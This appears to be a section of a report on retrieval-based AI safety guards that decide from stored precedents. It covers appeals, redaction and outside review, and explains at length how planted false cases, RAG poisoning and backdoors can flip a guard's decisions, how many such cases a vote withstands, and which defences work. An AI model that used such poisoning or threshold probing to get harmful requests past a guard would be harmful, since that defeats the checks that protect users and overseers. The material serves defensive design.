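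The totals also don't show whether users received a reason they could answer. A July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, quotes a reply to a user whose account had been deactivated. The reply upheld a "warning" and closed the case to further appeals. The complaint is unconfirmed and doesn't show how common such replies are. But even if the ban was right, such a reply would fail the user because it doesn't correctly identify the conduct or even the penalty.

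Appeals against single refusals would be harder to run. A user who gets a wrong refusal can rephrase the question in seconds, so few would wait days for a reviewer. Many refusals also come from the model's own training, so there is no case to distinguish or overrule. An operator could still let users flag a refusal with one click. It could then group the flagged refusals by the precedent behind them and have a person review the precedents with the most flags. One review could correct many refusals, including refusals to users who never complained.

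### Showing a case without exposing it

The case behind a refusal is often someone else's private conversation. The request in the neighbour case might include the neighbour's name and details of a family dispute. Removing names may not protect the privacy of the people involved if the person receiving the notice knows them.

A redacted summary is usually enough: "The operator refused to name a mixture of cleaners for somebody who wanted to make another person ill." It keeps the purpose and the kind of help requested, which are the facts a user needs to distinguish the case from their own. The DSA similarly requires platforms to submit their statements of reasons to a public database without personal data.

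Redaction fails when the decisive fact is itself identifying, such as a rare illness. The operator could then show an invented case with the same relevant facts. Changing one detail at a time, as Feng and colleagues do, would be a practical way to write one. The notice should say that the case is invented. The operator should also check that the guard treats it like the original, for example by substituting it for the original and seeing whether decisions on a set of test requests stay the same. A reviewer should still see the original, because a careless or self-serving rewrite could make a weak precedent look strong.

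Disclosure can also help attackers. If a notice gives the similarity as 0.91 and the threshold as 0.90, an attacker learns that a slight rewording may be enough to get below the threshold. The operator can leave those numbers out without much harm to honest users. Disclosing the facts behind a decision still carries some risk, because some people will falsely claim a safety purpose once they learn that it matters.

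How much of a past case the user sees should depend on the harm that revealing it could cause. A full summary of a case about mixing cleaners reveals little, because most people already know, or can easily find out, that certain cleaners shouldn't be mixed. For a request about biological weapons, the user might see only the rule and the general subject, while an authorised reviewer sees the whole case. This weakens the user's appeal, because they have to rely on the reviewer to notice how their request differs from the past case.

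Attackers could also file repeated appeals to learn where the line between allowed and prohibited content lies. The DSA requires platforms to issue a warning and then suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them at YouTube. The totals don't show how many of those users also had valid complaints.

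### A company is not a court

Unlike a court, a company's appeals team works for one of the parties, and that party also wrote the policy the team applies, runs the guard and would pay for reopening old decisions. The high reversal rates show that internal reviewers correct many mistakes, but these reviewers are less likely to find that a policy is unfair or that a precedent with thousands of dependent decisions was wrong from the start.

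Outside reviewers certified under the DSA must be independent, but Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* states that their decisions don't bind the company. The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta, but the Board hears a tiny share of cases. An operator of a precedent store could combine the two approaches by agreeing in advance to enter an outside body's decisions as its highest-ranking records, which its own staff could distinguish but not overrule.

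Such a body would also need direct access to the store and the logs. Appeals Centre Europe can decide disputes, but in most of them it couldn't examine the content because it relied on the platform to provide it.

Independent reviewers apply a platform's rules but don't write them. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. If a company adopted a rule against answering any question about dangerous mixtures, such a reviewer would have to uphold the refusal of the cleaning question. Changing the rule would take public pressure, a law or a court ruling.

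Appeals also leave out people whom a wrong answer might harm. On a platform, somebody who sees a threatening post can report it and complain if it stays up. Such disputes made up 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible cases, and where it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 63% of the time. People at risk from a private chat can't complain because they don't see it. A neighbour, for example, never learns that somebody asked how to make them ill. An outside reviewer could partly make up for this by sampling answers that the guard allowed and challenging the doubtful ones on behalf of the people at risk.

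## False and planted cases in the store

Appeals and user reports let people outside the company correct the store, but they also let false information in. A wrong precedent does more lasting damage than a single wrong decision, because the guard applies it to similar requests until somebody finds it.

### How false cases arise

Many false cases are honest mistakes. Moderators misread posts or lack context, and quality checks catch only some of the errors. For the CaseLaw experiments, Lu and colleagues had expert moderators label posts in five rounds. Each round included a double-blind review of a random 10% of the labels, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

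Other cases were correct when decided but became wrong when the policy changed. A check at the time would not have caught them, so the operator has to recheck the store after each policy revision. Near-duplicates make either kind of error worse, because each copy counts toward the new decision.

Poisoning means deliberately adding false cases to get harmful requests allowed or harmless ones refused. Honest mistakes tend to be spread over many subjects, but planted cases cluster around the requests they are meant to affect, so the average accuracy of the labels is a poor measure of poisoning. Six false records are only 0.015% of a 40,000-record store, but they could determine the decisions on most questions about cleaning products.

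### Who can add a case

The risk depends on who can write to the store, directly or through an automatic process.

| System | Who or what adds entries | How outsiders can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | The operator, who selects 100 examples | Only through the material the operator selects from |
| CaseLaw | Moderators, and the guard's own decisions after a sample check | By posting content that the guard misjudges |
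| GuardrailAgent | The system, when its second check flags an answer | By sending prompts |
| LiSA | A language model, working from users' reports | By reporting errors |

A small store that only the operator edits is hard to tamper with, but it learns nothing until the operator updates it. LiSA learns from reported errors within a day, which gives the people who report them much more influence. Kim and colleagues require about five matching reports before a broad rule takes effect, which is little protection against a coordinated group.

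Guards that learn by fine-tuning instead of retrieving past cases have a similar problem. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting about 1% of a rapid-response classifier's training data could make it fail on most targeted inputs.

### How many false cases a vote survives

Suppose the 16 precedents nearest to the cleaning question all qualify to vote, and they favour allowing it by 13 to 3. The store then gains some false refusals that are closer to the question than the existing precedents. The guard still counts only 16 votes, so each false refusal replaces an existing precedent. In the worst case, every precedent replaced was a vote to allow.

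| False refusals added | Votes to allow | Votes to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3 | Allow |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | Allow |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | Allow |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | Refuse |

Each false case narrows the gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result survives any e false cases as long as:

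2e < a − b

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove this for kNN in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. If a fixed rule awards ties to the original winner, the condition relaxes to 2e ≤ a − b. The result of a 13–3 vote therefore withstands four false cases in general and five under such a rule. CaseLaw breaks ties by mean similarity, which would favour false cases that lie very close to the request, so its operator should assume a limit of four.

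The number of false cases needed can be higher, because each new record pushes out the most distant of the 16, whatever that record's label. If the three refusals were the most distant records, the first three false cases would only replace them, and it would take eight to produce a tie. An insider who can relabel existing records avoids this problem, because changing an allow vote to a refusal always narrows the gap by two.

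The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every record has one equal vote. kNNGuard's distance weights break this assumption.
- The false cases don't affect the encoder or the model that rewrites requests.
- The search finds the true nearest records and breaks ties in distance by a fixed rule. CaseLaw's approximate search doesn't guarantee this, and one addition could then change more than one vote.

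The margin also has to be calculated only from the retrieved records that meet their thresholds. If only six of CaseLaw's 16 did and split five to one, two false cases could produce a tie.

When 16 retrieved cases vote on a decision, even a unanimous result is guaranteed to withstand only up to seven false cases, however large the store is. An operator could log the vote margin of every decision and send close decisions to a reviewer, at least on subjects where a mistake would be serious.

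### Certified guarantees and their limits

Jia and colleagues use the margin to calculate certified accuracy, a level that a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below no matter how someone alters up to a given number of training examples. A test item counts towards certified accuracy if the classifier labels it correctly and the margin is wide enough.

The method was tested on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects. It was compared with two methods that train many classifiers on different parts of the data and take a vote. One false example can corrupt several of those classifiers but only one neighbour. With up to 1,000 altered MNIST examples, the method's certified accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of the other two.

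That result came from radius nearest neighbours, a version in which every example within a fixed distance votes. This helps a precedent store because new records don't push out old ones. Someone who can only add records would need ten false refusals to tie a 13–3 vote, instead of five. CaseLaw already has thresholds, so its operator could get this benefit by removing the limit of 16 and letting every record that meets its threshold vote.

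Jia and colleagues' version of kNN had 5,000 voters. If all of them agree, it can tolerate up to 2,499 false examples. A guard could hardly use that many voters, because in a store of 40,000 precedents, most of the 5,000 nearest to the cleaning question would have nothing to do with cleaning. The experiments show the same trade-off. With fewer voters, accuracy was higher on clean data but fell faster as the number of false examples grew.

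A better embedding widens the voting margins without adding neighbors to the vote. When the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, kNN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 43% with up to 500 altered examples. They assumed that nobody had tampered with CLIP itself.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the total size of the changes to the training data. It protects against backdoors, which are small patterns in training examples that make a classifier mislabel later inputs containing the same pattern. The method calculates how the vote would come out if random noise were added to the examples. If one label wins clearly enough, a sufficiently small pattern cannot change the result.

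With three neighbours, certified accuracy on inputs that had fooled an ordinary classifier was 33% to 42% for a spam-detection dataset of email features, but only 0.8% to 1.6% for MNIST and 1.6% to 1.8% for CIFAR-10. Even with higher accuracy, the guarantee would suit a precedent store badly, because a planted case can be an entirely new text or an accurate copy of a real request with a false label, and neither is a small change to an existing record's content.

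### Why the count fails when a model reads the cases

If a system decides by a vote among the retrieved cases, a false case adds only one vote. A language model reads all the cases together, so a false one can change how the model interprets the others, and three sound precedents may not outweigh it.

Even harmless text can change a guard's verdicts. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added Wikipedia passages to material that five language-model guards had already judged. This changed the verdicts on about 11% of harmful requests and 8% of chatbot answers. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% had been right before. One passage caused much of the effect, and further passages added little. The passages were background information, not precedents, but the result shows that the effect on a guard doesn't depend simply on the number of texts added.

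An operator can restore a guarantee by having the model read the cases separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for a system that answers factual questions from retrieved passages. The system divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers so that no single group can dominate. On one set of questions, it answered 71% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under a limited attack. The ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack but had no guarantee under one. In actual attacks, the new design cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

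The method should be easier to apply to a guard, because "allow" and "refuse" are simpler to combine than free text. The model would judge the request once with each precedent, and each verdict would count as one vote. Case Law Grounding comes close to this, since GPT-4 Turbo judged the relevance of each past case separately. But the model could no longer compare the bathroom case with the neighbour case, and that comparison is the main reason to have it read them.

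*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) keeps some of that ability by having the model read random samples of cases. The system protects the memory of AI agents that answer questions about a company's internal information. It retrieves 20 entries, gives the model five of them at random, and repeats this five times. It then adopts the verdict that most of the five answers support.

If one of the 20 entries is false, a random sample of five includes it 25% of the time. The worst assumption is that the model gives the wrong answer whenever it sees the false entry. The majority is then wrong if at least three of the five samples include it, which has a probability of:

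10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

In the experiment, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 93% to 100% without a defence. The protection was much weaker in a store with only 11 entries to choose from, where the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. More false entries would also weaken it. By the same calculation, two false entries among the 20 would raise the limit from 10.4% to about 40%.

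### Controls before a case counts

These limits on influence work best when few false cases reach the store. The operator's first control is provenance, a reliable record of where each case came from and who approved it. In Sharma's system, a server uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry from its content, session and time. The agent ignores entries without a valid code. This reduced the success rate of entries planted without the key to 0%.

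The signed data in a precedent store should include each entry's label, threshold and approver. Otherwise, someone with database access could reverse a decision without invalidating its signature. A valid signature shows only that an entry came through the approved route, so an authorised person can still add a false one.

Filters that inspect only an entry's content can't replace provenance. Sharma proves that no such fixed filter is guaranteed to stop every false entry, and three simple filters missed all the false entries in the experiment. Precedents are even harder to filter by content, because a planted case can have ordinary text and a false label.

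The person who reports an error shouldn't be the one who approves the new case. The reviewer should see the original request, the policy, and earlier cases from the same source. Random checks can miss false records, so reviewers should also check the records likely to affect the most decisions. If a batch of 1,000 records contains six false ones and a reviewer checks 100 at random, there is about a 53% chance that the sample contains none of the six. If the sample contains one, the reviewer still agrees with 99% of it, and the batch passes a test that requires 95% agreement.

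New cases can wait in quarantine, where the guard logs how they would have affected its decisions without using them. Quarantine delays the response to a new jailbreak, so an urgent refusal case could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a reviewer confirms it. A case that allows a risky request should wait for approval, since the operator can't take back a harmful answer.

Before a case leaves quarantine, the operator should run the updated guard on a fixed set of test requests, as Kim and colleagues did with LiSA. This test detects general damage, but it may include no requests similar to a planted case. The operator should therefore also rerun recent requests that resemble the new case and compare the guard's decisions with and without it.

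Limits on each source reduce the damage from anything that passes these checks. The operator could count all records from one source, or all near-duplicates with the same label, as one vote. Six copies of a mistaken refusal would then move the 13–3 vote only to 12–4. The copies could stay in the store, along with the useful pairs that differ in one detail and have different labels. Limits per source help only if the operator can tell sources apart, so the operator shouldn't automatically treat several new accounts as independent.

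The operator also needs an alert for any record that starts to decide many outcomes. In a voting guard, a program can recalculate the day's decisions, leaving out one new record at a time, and count how many change. Reviewers can then start with the record that has the highest count. A high count doesn't prove poisoning, because a good precedent against a widespread jailbreak would also have one.

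### Results for defences at retrieval

Other defences try to spot or weaken false entries when the system retrieves them. Researchers have tested them mostly on factual questions, so the results may not carry over exactly to guards. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports two such defences. With one search model, they cut the attack success rate from up to 90% to between 0% and 6%. *RAGuard* (2026) combines a search model trained on false passages with a filter on what it retrieves, and no attack succeeded in any of the defended set-ups.

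RAGuard doesn't protect against somebody who floods the store with irrelevant records, because a filter can only remove what the search has found. If those records crowd the bathroom case out of the results, removing them doesn't bring it back. The operator has to limit what enters the store, or search further down the list after removing a record.

Some defences work only while false entries are rare. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 wrong answers when one of the five retrieved passages was false, but none when all five were. It probably failed because there were no genuine passages for the false ones to stand out from.

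Dahal and Xiong also show why an operator should check whether a defence causes new errors. They ran every question with and without false passages, and with and without the defence. On one set of 100 questions, a defence called TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 wrong answers and introduce 20 others. But this count treated any answer that mentioned the false claim as wrong, even if the answer rejected it. When they read those 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 prevented errors and 6 new ones.

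Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of its answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%. A similar instruction in a guard's prompt may not protect the guard from false precedents.

### Finding and removing a false case

Operators usually discover a false case that gets past every control when it causes a wrong decision. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that lets users report a wrong answer, after which the system looks for the stored texts responsible. A voting guard makes this search easier because its log already lists the records that voted. Once a reviewer confirms that one of those records is false, the operator can look for others with similar text or from the same source or batch.

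Deleting a record removes its vote immediately and completely. The operator should keep a copy outside the store as evidence and add the affected request to the fixed tests. The operator should also check anything derived from the record. LiSA rebuilds its local rules from the reported cases at each update, so a deleted false report stops affecting them at the next update. But the system keeps its broad rules separately, and the operator would have to find and delete any based on the false report by hand.

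If there are too many false records to find individually, the operator can roll the store back to an earlier version. This also removes genuine corrections made since then, including successful appeals and precedents against new jailbreaks, which the operator should check and add back. Deleting all records from one compromised source loses less. In Sharma's system, changing the secret key invalidates every earlier entry, so a separate key for each source would work better in a precedent store.

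Removing a bad example's effect from trained weights is much less certain. Training on the example changes many weights slightly, and deleting it from the training data doesn't change them back. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples without full retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of unlearning, summarises experiments in which these methods had to forget sets of only poisoned examples. The methods often failed to remove the behaviour those examples had caused.

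In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), 50 training steps were enough to give a language model a backdoor, and 20 more largely suppressed it. But the researchers knew which pattern triggered the backdoor, and an operator who has just discovered a problem often doesn't know the trigger.

Developers can also limit a bad example's influence on trained models in advance, but this takes more computation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test with 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, that vote on every word. When the researchers manipulated 10% of the data, attacks on one subject succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the group. A nearest-neighbour vote also limits each example's influence, without extra training.

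Retraining from scratch works only if the operator has found all the bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the new model will learn the same behaviour from any that remain in the data. A store has the same weakness, since an undiscovered false case still counts in the vote. But after each deletion, the operator of a store can rerun the reported request within seconds. If the decision is still wrong, the operator can next check the records counted in the new vote.
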